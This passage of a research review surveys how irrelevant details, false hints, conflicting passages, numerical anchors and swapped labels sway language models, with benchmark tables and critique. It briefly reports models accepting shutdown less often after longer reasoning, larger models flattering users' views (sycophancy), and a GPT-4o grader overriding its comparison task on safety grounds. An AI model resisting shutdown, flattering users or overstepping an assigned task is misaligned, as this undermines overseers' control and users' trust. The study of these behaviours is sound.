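That small model may leak less because its output often doesn't depend on the first sentence. Smilga noticed that the two smallest models tended to write the same continuation whatever the prompt mentioned. The 0.5-billion-parameter model continued "She saw a" with "tree in the yard" whether the house was charcoal black, emerald green or coral orange. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote something different for each colour, including "ghostly figure" for the black house and "squirrel on the roof" for the brown one.

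Continuations that stay the same whatever the colour pull the Leak-Rate towards 50%. If outputs that respond to the colour move closer to it 80% of the time, a model that responds to the colour in a third of its prompts would have a Leak-Rate of 60%, and one that responds in three quarters would have 72.5%. These hypothetical rates are close to the BERTScore results for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models on the colour prompts, even though the calculation assumes equally strong associations in both. A rising Leak-Rate could therefore reflect more varied and fluent writing that takes more account of the prompt.

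A better control would replace the colour instead of removing it, and would score the same fixed answers each time. For example, one could compute

A = log [P(bus driver | yellow) / P(firefighter | yellow)] − log [P(bus driver | red) / P(firefighter | red)].

A model that ignores the colour gets A = 0. A general preference for one of the jobs cancels out, and writing ability doesn't affect A because the model doesn't generate any text. The test should also include prompts where the colour is a real clue, such as "His work vehicle is yellow". If A grew with size equally for both kinds of prompt, larger models would just be using colour more. If A grew faster for prompts like "He likes yellow", larger models would be worse at separating relevant details from irrelevant ones.

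### Leaking mood

An irrelevant sentence can also affect the tone of the output. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) call this expression leakage in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* They put an emotional sentence before the start of an unrelated one, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". A sentiment classifier then checks whether the completion is more negative than the completion of "Her passion is" alone, or more positive if the added sentence was happy. As with the Leak-Rate, a score of 50% means no effect.

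The study used 60 sentence openings written by hand and another 200 that a program assembled from web text. The table gives expression leakage as a percentage, with models ordered from smallest to largest.

| Models | Hand-written prompts | Automatic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base (1B, 3B, 8B) | 73, 75, 74 | 66, 64, 61 |
| Llama 3, instruct (1B, 3B, 8B) | 73, 67, 65 | 80, 72, 66 |
| Qwen2.5, base (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B) | 74, 70, 68 | 76, 73, 71 |
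| Qwen2.5, instruct (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B) | 77, 73, 67 | 82, 75, 69 |

Expression leakage fell as models got larger in seven of the eight series and stayed flat in the other. This trend is more dependable than any of those for semantic leakage because the results agree across two families and two sets of prompts. However, the series cover only a narrow range of small models, and the largest fall was 14 points (the paper's text gives 16).

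The effect of instruction tuning on leakage seems to depend on model size. In both families and on both prompt sets, tuning had its least favourable effect on the smallest model and its most favourable effect on the largest. On the hand-written prompts, it lowered leakage by 8 or 9 points in the two larger Llama models. On the automatic prompts, it raised leakage in two of the three Qwen2.5 models and in all three Llama models, by 14 points in the smallest Llama model, 8 in the middle one and 5 in the largest. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

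Telling the instruct models to ignore irrelevant information lowered expression leakage in four of twelve cases and raised it in six.

Köprü and colleagues also measured semantic leakage on these prompts, and in all eight series it was lower in the largest model than in the smallest. This conflicts with Smilga's results, although both studies tested the three smallest Qwen2.5 instruct models and used a version of SentenceBERT. The inserted text may explain the difference, since Smilga's prompts mostly added a colour, while those of Köprü and colleagues described an event that a story could continue. After "She received an angry phone call. The painting reveals", the 1.5-billion-parameter instruct model wrote "she had been burglarized", which follows from the phone call but makes little sense for the painting. A small model would get a high leakage score if it lost track of the second sentence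 like this, and a low score if it ignored the first.

### Secret words in stories

Longer texts give a detail more opportunities to influence the writing. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without mentioning it or hinting at it. A reader model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

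No story contained its secret word, but the words often affected the plot. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose secret word was "violin", wrote about finding "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". Readers correctly matched stories from five of the seven main models 64% to 79% of the time.

In two model families, the effect was much stronger in the larger models. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Gemma 3 scored 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. Both stories in each pair have a secret word, so this design is closer to the control suggested above than a comparison with no detail at all would be.

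However, each model normally read its own stories, and a small model may be a poor reader. The choice of reader affects the results, since DeepSeek V3.2 matched 78% of its own stories correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched 87% of the same stories. Holtzman and West used outside readers only for five large models, so it is unclear how much of the size trend is due to the writing. The comparison between two Claude tiers is more reliable because the same two models read both sets of stories. Opus matched 78% of its own stories and 66% of Sonnet's, while DeepSeek matched 67% of Opus's and 57% of Sonnet's.

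Holtzman and West suggest that part of the reason may be that larger models write more varied text. When they asked for a short joke instead of a story, all five models they tested scored between 46% and 55%. Opus wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and an output that never changes, like the small Qwen2.5 model's tree in the yard, cannot reveal anything about the prompt.

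The experiment also shows that a score below 50% can indicate influence. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid every association with the secret word, six of the seven scored well below 50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 9%. Opus, whose secret word was "patience", wrote about a man who smashes his furniture and drives off at high speed. The stories were so far from the secret word's meaning that readers usually chose the other word.

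### Irrelevant facts in maths problems

Irrelevant detail can cause clear errors in a maths problem because, unlike a story, it has a correct answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) created an early test of this, GSM-IC, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 school maths problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and inserted one irrelevant sentence into each. The sentence could be on or off topic, and the number in it could be plausible or far too large. Combining these options produced 58,052 problems.

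One such sentence noticeably reduced the accuracy of models at the time. The test is now mostly of historical interest. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that reasoning models maintain high accuracy on it.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, GSM-DC, which controls both the length of the solution and the number of irrelevant statements. Each problem starts as a network of quantities. For example, one campus has 3 supermarkets of a certain chain, and a science park has one more than that. A program finds the steps that lead to the answer, then adds quantities that aren't needed for the solution. All the quantities have the same form, so a model has to work out which ones matter.

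A program checks every step of the written solution and marks the whole solution wrong if any step contains a mistake. On five-step problems, increasing the number of irrelevant statements from 1 to 15 reduced accuracy from 43% to 19% for xAI's Grok-3 and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. The odds of a correct solution fell by a factor of about 3 for Grok-3 and 17 for GPT-4.1, although the GPT-4.1 figure is imprecise because it depends on about two correct solutions out of a hundred. Accuracy on the final answer alone stayed higher and fell less.

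Yang and colleagues describe the error rate E with a power law in the number m of irrelevant statements, E ∝ m^δ. For Grok-3, they estimate δ at 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems, and conclude that irrelevant statements do more harm when the solution is longer. The five-step estimate doesn't fit the step accuracies. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between 1 and 15 statements, which is impossible from a starting rate of 57%. The actual rise to 81% corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13.

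They also suggest that a model's capacity determines its error rate when there are few irrelevant statements, while the length of the problem determines how quickly errors increase. This is plausible, but they base it on a comparison of Grok-3 and GPT-4.1, which come from different developers. They also tested Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and all of them became less accurate as irrelevant statements were added.

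Training can greatly change a model's robustness without changing its size. Yang and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama on 30,000 problems. After training on problems without irrelevant statements, it solved 82% of problems without them but only 36% of problems with them. After training on problems with many irrelevant statements, it still solved 82% of problems without them, and it solved 78% of problems with them. These figures are for problems of up to 15 steps, the range used in training. On longer problems with irrelevant statements, even the model trained with many such statements solved only 19%.

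### Larger and smaller models with irrelevant text

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo et al., 2026) tested seven reasoning models on NoisyBench, a collection of 11 existing benchmarks with text added to the prompts. The added text was a random document, a random chat between a user and a model, or a passage that another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Two pairs of models can be compared within the same family. The table shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

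| Model | No added text | Random document | Random chat | Similar-looking passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.7% | 39.9% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 71.0% | 51.6% | 64.3% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0% | 71.3% | 72.3% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |

Random documents hurt the larger Qwen model less than the smaller one, but hurt Gemini Pro more than Flash. Similar-looking passages hurt the larger model more in both families and almost eliminated its advantage. Both families showed the same pattern on BBEH-Mini, a set of reasoning puzzles, where such passages lowered Pro's accuracy from 70.2% to 35.2% and Flash's from 51.2% to 30.8%. A more capable model can therefore lose more accuracy and still score higher.

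On average across all 11 benchmarks, the larger Qwen model lost a smaller share of its score than the smaller one with every kind of added text, but Gemini Pro lost slightly more than Flash.

The Qwen pair is a weak test of whether size matters. The larger model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, fewer than the smaller model. Without any added text, it also scored 56.0% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 82.7% for the smaller model. That result is surprising enough to suggest a problem with the measurement.

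Two of the paper's more dramatic claims also need qualification. The largest fall it reports, about 80%, is for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's output. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and this model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by 45%. They also write that random text can cause misaligned behaviour, citing Gemini Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on a test of social bias. In their table, 60.5% is the score with the similar-looking passages, and the score with a random document is 90.0%.

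### What longer reasoning does

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. They tested nine thinking models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

They varied the length of the reasoning in two experiments. In one, they asked for more or less reasoning, for example by setting a token limit. In the other, they let each model choose the length, sampled five answers to every question and compared the shorter answers with the longer.

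| Task | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant probabilities in the prompt | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five irrelevant statements when it chose its own length; o3 was fairly stable |
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant Python code in the prompt | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80% with set lengths; R1 showed no clear change; o3 improved with set lengths |
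| Predicting a student's grade from their habits | Several models relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which predict grades less well |
| Logic puzzles with many clues | Mixed results with set lengths; accuracy fell when models chose their own length |
| Questions about being switched off | Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of answers with short reasoning and 47% with long reasoning; o3 rose from 72% to 76% |

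The counting tasks are the most direct test of distraction. A typical prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange", adds statements about probabilities, and ends with the question of how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. The models' reasoning often began with the irrelevant numbers, moved on to the simple answer, then returned to the numbers. Gema and colleagues note that the models were trying to use everything in the prompt. This often helps, since most maths problems contain few irrelevant numbers.

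The OpenAI models resisted these statements better but had trouble with familiar wording. One question mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often attempted the full birthday paradox calculation. Adding irrelevant statements to such questions improved o3's accuracy, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

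The errors in predicting grades were easier to fix. When Opus 4 reasoned for longer without examples, it relied less on study hours, the habit most closely related to the real grades. Showing it other students with their grades largely corrected this. In its longest answers to the logic puzzles, the model tested too many possibilities and kept returning to deductions it had already made.

Comparing the two ways of varying length also helps to separate cause from effect. When a model chooses its own length, a long answer may be a result of distraction, because a model that starts to analyse irrelevant numbers will write more. On the counting task with probabilities, R1's accuracy fell steeply with longer reasoning when the model chose the length, but not when the researchers set it, which suggests that distraction was making its reasoning longer. Opus 4's accuracy fell in both experiments,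 so longer reasoning probably did cause some of its errors.

These declines come from tasks that Gema and colleagues selected or designed to produce them. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM-IC or on three other standard sets of arithmetic problems. It also did little harm on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. More parameters and more reasoning can therefore affect the same task differently.

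Lee and colleagues report that longer reasoning also goes with lower accuracy on NoisyBench. In one analysis, the models wrote more and made more mistakes when the added text more closely resembled the question. The length of the added text did not explain this, since longer added text did not lead to longer answers. But the resemblance could have caused both the longer reasoning and the errors, so the analysis does not show that shorter reasoning would have prevented the errors.

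## False statements and suggested answers

Unlike a stray detail such as a favourite colour, a false statement has to compete with the model's stored knowledge.

A model should sometimes answer from the prompt rather than from what it learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of football's world champions. A model trained before the 2026 final has learned that Argentina holds the men's title, and it should drop that answer if the prompt contains the news that Spain won. But if a prompt gives London as the capital of Poland, the model should still answer Warsaw, unless the user is asking what the text says.

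Resisting the context can also be a mistake. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) had GPT-4o check answers against a reference. One question asked whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the passage recommended motor oil, among other remedies. The reference answer was "yes", and the response matched it. GPT-4o was only supposed to compare the two, but it marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous.

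### Deceptive hints

In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) added a wrong hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" when the right answer was B. They tested a smaller and a larger instruct model from each of four families on ten benchmarks. They took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model could not reason in writing first. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects, and on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions.

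| Family (smaller, larger) | MMLU, no hint | MMLU, false hint | LogiQA2, no hint | LogiQA2, false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 68%, 82% | 14%, 58% | 55%, 71% | 29%, 32% |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B) | 42%, 50% | 2%, 18% | 36%, 52% | 9%, 4% |
| Phi-3 (mini, medium) | 70%, 76% | 28%, 41% | 57%, 63% | 39%, 35% |
| Mistral (7B, 8x22B) | 60%, 68% | 25%, 35% | 52%, 59% | 20%, 19% |

Samsami and colleagues measure the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when given the false hints. On MMLU, the smaller Llama model lost 79% and the larger one lost 29%. In all four families, the larger model lost a smaller share on MMLU and on five other benchmarks, most of which test science or everyday knowledge.

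This measure is somewhat biased against small models, because more of their correct answers are lucky guesses and a model that is only guessing has no better basis for an answer than the hint. But subtracting the expected number of lucky guesses changes the two Llama losses only to 76% and 24%, and the larger model still loses less in the other three families.

LogiQA2 is a clear exception. The larger model lost a greater share of its accuracy in every family, and in three of the four it scored lower than the smaller model. The larger models also followed true hints more often. In Llama, for example, true hints raised accuracy to 87% in the smaller model and 98% in the larger. A model can't recall the answer to a new logic puzzle, so the larger models may have relied more on the hint, whether it was true or false. On MathQA, a set of maths problems, the larger model lost less in two families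 and more in the other two.

The larger models used true hints, so their resistance to false ones did not come from ignoring all hints. But when the questions were hard enough, even a large model followed almost every hint. On the difficult science questions in GPQA, Llama-3.1-70B answered 42% correctly without a hint, 100% with a true hint and 3% with a false one.

Samsami and colleagues also told the models to choose a wrong answer on purpose. On MMLU, this lowered the larger Llama model's accuracy from 82% to 18% and the smaller one's from 68% to 43%. They take this as a sign that larger models follow instructions better, but a model has to know the right answer to avoid it, so the test partly measures knowledge. There were also exceptions on ARC, a set of school science questions. The larger Llama model still gave the right answer 66% of the time, compared with 44% for the smaller one,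 and the larger Gemma model's accuracy rose from 58% to 69%.

In a third check, for memorisation, Samsami and colleagues deleted the MMLU questions and left only the answer options. All but the smallest model still scored above chance, and so did DCLM-7B, whose training data did not include MMLU. A model can therefore often infer the answer from the options alone, so a score above chance doesn't prove that it has memorised the test. The larger models may still have memorised more of the test than the smaller ones, and Samsami and colleagues accept that memorisation may have contributed to the larger models' resistance.

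### Bare statements and supporting passages

Fouilhé and colleagues compared two versions of a false claim in 31 open models. The short version, like a hint, gives no reason to believe the claim. It states, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. The longer version is a more persuasive, coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborates the same claim. The 2,146 questions cover six kinds of fact, including capitals, book authors and official languages, and come from a dataset that Li, Chen and Tong (2025) created in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*.

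The table shows how often models gave the false answer, ordered from the smallest model to the largest.

| Family | Bare false statement | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, base (0.6B to 14B) | 89%, 77%, 61%, 39%, 40% | 95%, 96%, 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Qwen3, further trained (0.6B to 32B) | 76%, 80%, 64%, 71%, 49%, 48% | 97%, 93%, 90%, 94%, 96%, 94% |
| Pythia (160M to 12B) | 71%, 86%, 76%, 85%, 76%, 70%, 81% | 82%, 92%, 92%, 92%, 93%, 94%, 92% |
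| Ministral 3, base (3B, 8B, 14B) | 79%, 76%, 73% | 97%, 97%, 97% |
| Ministral 3, instruct (3B, 8B, 14B) | 67%, 44%, 44% | 71%, 76%, 75% |

Larger Qwen3 models resisted false claims much better than smaller ones when the claim was a single sentence, but not when it came in a coherent passage. The 14-billion-parameter base model followed the false claim 40% of the time when it was a single sentence and 96% of the time when it had supporting text. The instruct versions of Ministral resisted the passages better than any other models, although the larger two did no better than the smallest.

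Larger models keep the right answer more often after a bare false statement partly because they have learned more of the right answers to begin with. Without any false statement, accuracy on these facts rose from 28% in the smallest Qwen3 base model to 64% in the largest. Capitals are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name most of them. On capitals, the average share of prompts on which the Qwen3 base models kept the right answer rose from 14% to 28%. In Pythia it rose from 3% at 160 million parameters to 64% at 2.8 billion, then dropped to 34% at 6.9 billion and 44% at 12 billion. In the further-trained Qwen3 models it was 29% at 8 billion parameters, 1% at 14 billion and 12% at 32 billion.

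These reversals may be due as much to the wording of the question as to the models. The further-trained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters never preferred the right capital when the prompt ended in an ordinary question, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. In Pythia, the difference between the most and least favourable wordings grew from 23 percentage points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest. A test with only one wording can therefore make the same large model seem completely susceptible or almost immune.

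Larger Pythia models were also better at using the statement's meaning. Changing it to say that London is *not* the capital of Poland made almost no difference to the smallest model, which preferred the false answer at least 96% of the time either way. In the largest model, the change reduced the preference for the false answer from 51% to 9%. This suggests that the smallest model was mostly copying the name. But repeating the original false statement once raised the preference for the false answer to between 85% and 97% at every size. The weaker effect of false statements on larger models, which Kukreja and colleagues also found, may therefore apply mainly to claims that appear only once.

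Length alone does not explain the effect of coherent passages. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the bare statement and the question. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the preference for the false answer from 29% to 93%, about as much as a supporting passage might. In the further-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it lowered the preference by 28 points. Bare statements and passages also seem to act through partly different mechanisms. In Google's Gemma-2B, Li and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads with the strongest influence after bare statements had the opposite influence after coherent passages.

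Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that the quality of the false text may also explain a disagreement among older studies. In one study, researchers replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time. In another, models read fluently written false passages and followed them about 96% of the time. Swapping a name leaves other details that still fit the original, and these may reveal that the new name is wrong.

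### Instructions about which source to use

Most of these tests did not specify whether the model should answer from the text or from memory. Sun and colleagues did specify this, using tasks that required the model to copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, or combine the passage with memory. In another task, they gave the model two conflicting passages.

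For each model, the researchers kept only questions on which it had consistently endorsed one answer and rejected the alternative. They paired each question with a passage that supported the model's answer, plausibly contradicted it, or implausibly contradicted it. For example, a model might answer that asteroid debris carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible alternative is that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one is that they came from a dance party.

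The table shows accuracy on the memory task, which here means how often the model gave the answer it had endorsed before.

| Model | Supporting passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |

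GPT-5.2 lost 55.5 percentage points when the passage plausibly contradicted it, despite instructions to ignore the passage and answer from its own belief. This is a serious failure to follow instructions, but the new answers were not necessarily false. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one defensible answer, so a model may have switched from one reasonable answer to another.

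Adding an explanation of why the other answer was right lowered accuracy on the memory task further, from 48.5% to 28.1% in the smaller Qwen model and from 25.7% to 4.1% in the larger.

When the task was to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its earlier answer, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points with implausible passages. Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence.

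The two families give conflicting evidence about size. On the memory task, plausible passages swayed the larger Qwen model more than the smaller one, but swayed the larger OLMo model less than the smaller one. The results on the task of answering from the passage suggest why. When the passage was a plausible contradiction, the larger Qwen model gave its answer more often than the smaller one (70.2% against 47.2%), while the larger OLMo model gave it less often (16.0% against 48.9%). The larger Qwen model therefore relied more on the passage whether or not it was supposed to, and the larger OLMo model relied on it less in both cases, so neither was simply better at choosing the right source.

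This comparison is rough because each model had its own set of questions, from 177 for the smaller OLMo model to 6,217 for the smaller Qwen model. The larger OLMo model also scored only 25.9% on the passage task even with a supporting passage, so it evidently had some other difficulty.

Jeripity Venkata found that commercial models could follow instructions well when told to use either a document or their own knowledge. He gave five models a one-sentence document that made a false claim about a film, book or similar subject. When told to use only the document, every model gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. Two open models gave it much more often, Llama 4 Maverick 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

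GPT-5.5's result looks far better than GPT-5.2's, but the two models were tested differently. Jeripity Venkata used one sentence and warned that the document might contain errors, while Sun and colleagues used a passage and gave no such warning.

### What makes a stored answer hold

Without an instruction to use their own knowledge, the commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's study almost always followed the false sentence. Claude did so 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 97.6%. Many of the 450 questions were obscure, and GPT-5.5 could answer only 62% of them correctly on its own, but lack of knowledge doesn't explain its behaviour. When the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer, it still followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

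Most of these models returned to the right answer when told to use their own knowledge, so they could still produce it. A user who writes that a particular person directed a film and then asks who directed it may well want the answer from the text. Giving that person's name can therefore be a reasonable response, and the high rates of such answers don't show that the models were misled.

The models switched answers less often when their own answer was already part of the conversation. Jeripity Venkata gave each model the question, with its earlier answer shown as its own reply, then introduced a "new source" that disagreed. Claude and GPT-5.5 switched about 85% and 84% of the time in this setup. He also compared obscure subjects with famous ones, measuring fame by visits to their Wikipedia pages.

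| Model | Obscure subjects | Middle group | Famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

Four of the five models switched at least 20 percentage points less often for famous subjects, while Gemini showed almost no difference. Famous facts usually appear more often in training data, so models have probably learned them more strongly. Each of the five models comes from a different developer, and the study does not compare model sizes within a family.

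Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models, including all but the smallest Pythia model, were more likely to keep the right capital for frequently mentioned countries. The pattern disappeared in the largest Qwen3 models, possibly because they had seen so much text that they knew even rarely mentioned countries well. A simpler explanation for the further-trained 14-billion-parameter model is that it kept the right capital only 1% of the time, which left almost no variation between countries. The base model of the same size kept 28% of capitals, with no advantage for frequently mentioned countries, which fits the first explanation better.

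### Numerical anchors

A number can suggest an answer even when it isn't presented as one. In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of estimates to move towards a number seen earlier, even if that number has nothing to do with the question.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested anchoring with 100 questions that have numerical answers. In one example, the right answer is 27 days, the low anchor is 15 and the high anchor is 49. One of the anchors appears in an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine at the start of the prompt. The model then chooses from nine values between 15 and 49, including the right answer and both anchors. A control prompt replaces the anchor in the slot machine sentence with a string of Xs.

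Because the model assigns a probability p(v) to each value v, its average answer is

E = Σ p(v) · v.

The anchoring effect is the change in this average as a fraction of the range of options:

shift = (E with anchor − E with control) / (highest option − lowest option).

A shift of 0.2 in the example would raise the average answer by about 7 days. Owusu and colleagues also measured how much the margin between the logits of the right answer and the anchor changed.

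| Model | Shift, low anchor | Shift, high anchor | Margin change, low anchor | Margin change, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −0.112 | +0.134 | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.035 | +0.042 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 | −0.78 | −1.41 |

All four models moved towards the anchor. The shift was about three times as large in base Qwen as in base Llama, although the models are similar in size. Instruction tuning strengthened the effect on the margin in both families but reduced the shift from high anchors in Llama. The margin and the shift can disagree because a large change in the margin has little effect on the average answer if the anchor still has a very low probability.

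The anchor is also one of the answer options, so some of the shift may come from copying the number instead of adjusting an estimate. Leaving the anchor out of the options would separate the two effects.

These results don't show how anchoring changes with size, since they include only one size from each model family. In the nearest comparison, from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, a misleading error count influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. However, that count was directly relevant to the task, so a model had more reason to use it than it would a number on a slot machine.

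### Confidence and accuracy

An earlier study by Owusu and Feldman (2026) may explain why some models resist anchors and others do not. According to the study, models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. This suggests that resistance depends on how much more confident a model is in its current answer than in the suggested one.

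Larger models may be both more accurate and more confident, which would make them better at rejecting false suggestions but could also make their remaining errors harder to correct. In an invented example, a small model is sure of 40 answers out of 100 and a large one is sure of 80. In both, 90% of the sure answers are right, and half of the unsure ones would be right without a suggestion. Suppose each model adopts the suggested answer whenever it is unsure and never when it is sure. False suggestions would then make the small model lose 30 right answers and the large one lose 10. Correct suggestions would fix 30 of the small model's 34 errors, but only 10 of the large model's 18.

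| Model | No suggestion | False suggestions | True suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 66 right | 36 right | 96 right |
| Large | 82 right | 72 right | 92 right |

The large model is far better protected against false suggestions, but it benefits less from true ones because it keeps its eight confident errors.

The hint experiments confirm the benefit but show little sign of this drawback. Larger models accepted true hints about as readily as smaller ones on most benchmarks, and on GPQA the larger Llama model accepted a correction on essentially every question it had got wrong. It probably had low confidence in those wrong answers. If larger models are also better at recognising which questions they can't answer, their greater confidence need not make them reject corrections.

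Confidence would also explain why resistance grew with model size on knowledge questions but not on logic puzzles, and why models are harder to sway on famous facts than on obscure ones. It fits Du and colleagues' finding that the difference in susceptibility between real and invented entities generally grew with size. However, the evidence is indirect, because neither Samsami and colleagues nor Jeripity Venkata compared each model's confidence in an answer with the chance that the answer would change. As models grow, anchoring may persist more than acceptance of false statements, because people and models seldom have the exact answer to an estimation question.

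### A user's opinion

A user's own view can also act as a suggestion. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, first released in 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that larger models were more likely to agree with the views a user expressed, a tendency known as sycophancy. Sun and colleagues cite this paper and two later ones for the finding that size and instruction tuning both strengthen sycophancy. More recently, Samsami and colleagues compared models within families using deceptive hints and found the opposite trend on most knowledge questions. The two results are compatible because a hint about a fact competes with an answer the model has stored, while many questions of opinion have no right answer. The models in the 2022 study are also several generations old, and in the newer test by Shin and colleagues, the effect of a user's distress on a model's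 encouragement had no consistent relation to the model's tier.

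## Examples with misleading labels

A prompt can also mislead a model through mislabelled worked examples. The model can learn a wrong rule from a set of them and apply it to new cases, whereas a single false statement gives it only one wrong fact.

### Film reviews with swapped labels

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews with labels, followed by a fifth for the model to label.

| Review | Label |
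|---|---|
| "A warm and funny film." | negative |
| "Two hours of boredom." | positive |
| "The whole cast is wonderful." | negative |
| "I left halfway through." | positive |
| "A delight from start to finish." | ? |

A model that goes by the labels' usual meaning will answer "positive", while one that follows the examples will answer "negative". Researchers usually score answers by that usual meaning, so a model that follows the examples perfectly gets a very low score. With two possible labels, an accuracy of 20% means the model's answers matched the swapped labels 80% of the time. An accuracy of 50% means its answers matched the usual meaning and the swapped labels equally often.

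A related test uses labels unrelated to the task, such as "foo" for bad reviews and "bar" for good ones, so the model has to work out from the examples what each label means.

### The 2023 experiments

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) ran both tests on five model families that are now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-3 (about 350 million to 175 billion parameters), InstructGPT and Codex (sizes not public), Google's PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion), and Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label. The swapped-label test covered six tasks with two labels each, including film reviews, hate speech and duplicate questions.

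Larger models were more accurate when all the labels were correct. As the researchers swapped more labels, the accuracy of small models fell only slightly, or at most to chance, while the largest models fell far below chance. With every label swapped, InstructGPT's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, and PaLM reached a low of 31%.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override the usual meaning of labels emerges with size, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. The accuracy of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters never fell below random guessing, and they count it as "small" because it behaved like the smaller GPT-3 models, which makes the conclusion partly circular. They also had to assume how the InstructGPT and Codex models rank by size. The cleanest comparison is among the three PaLM models, which had the same training data and differed only in size.

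Replacing ordinary labels with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar" also lowered accuracy much more in small models than in large ones, and large models gained more from additional examples. The difference depended on the task. Even small models did better than chance on film reviews, but only the largest PaLM model clearly did so on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Instruction tuning made the PaLM models better at learning new labels but less likely to reverse familiar ones. With meaningless labels, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 percentage points at 8 billion parameters. With swapped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Instruction tuning can't always make models less likely to reverse labels, because text-davinci-002 is also tuned and followed the swapped labels more than any PaLM model did.

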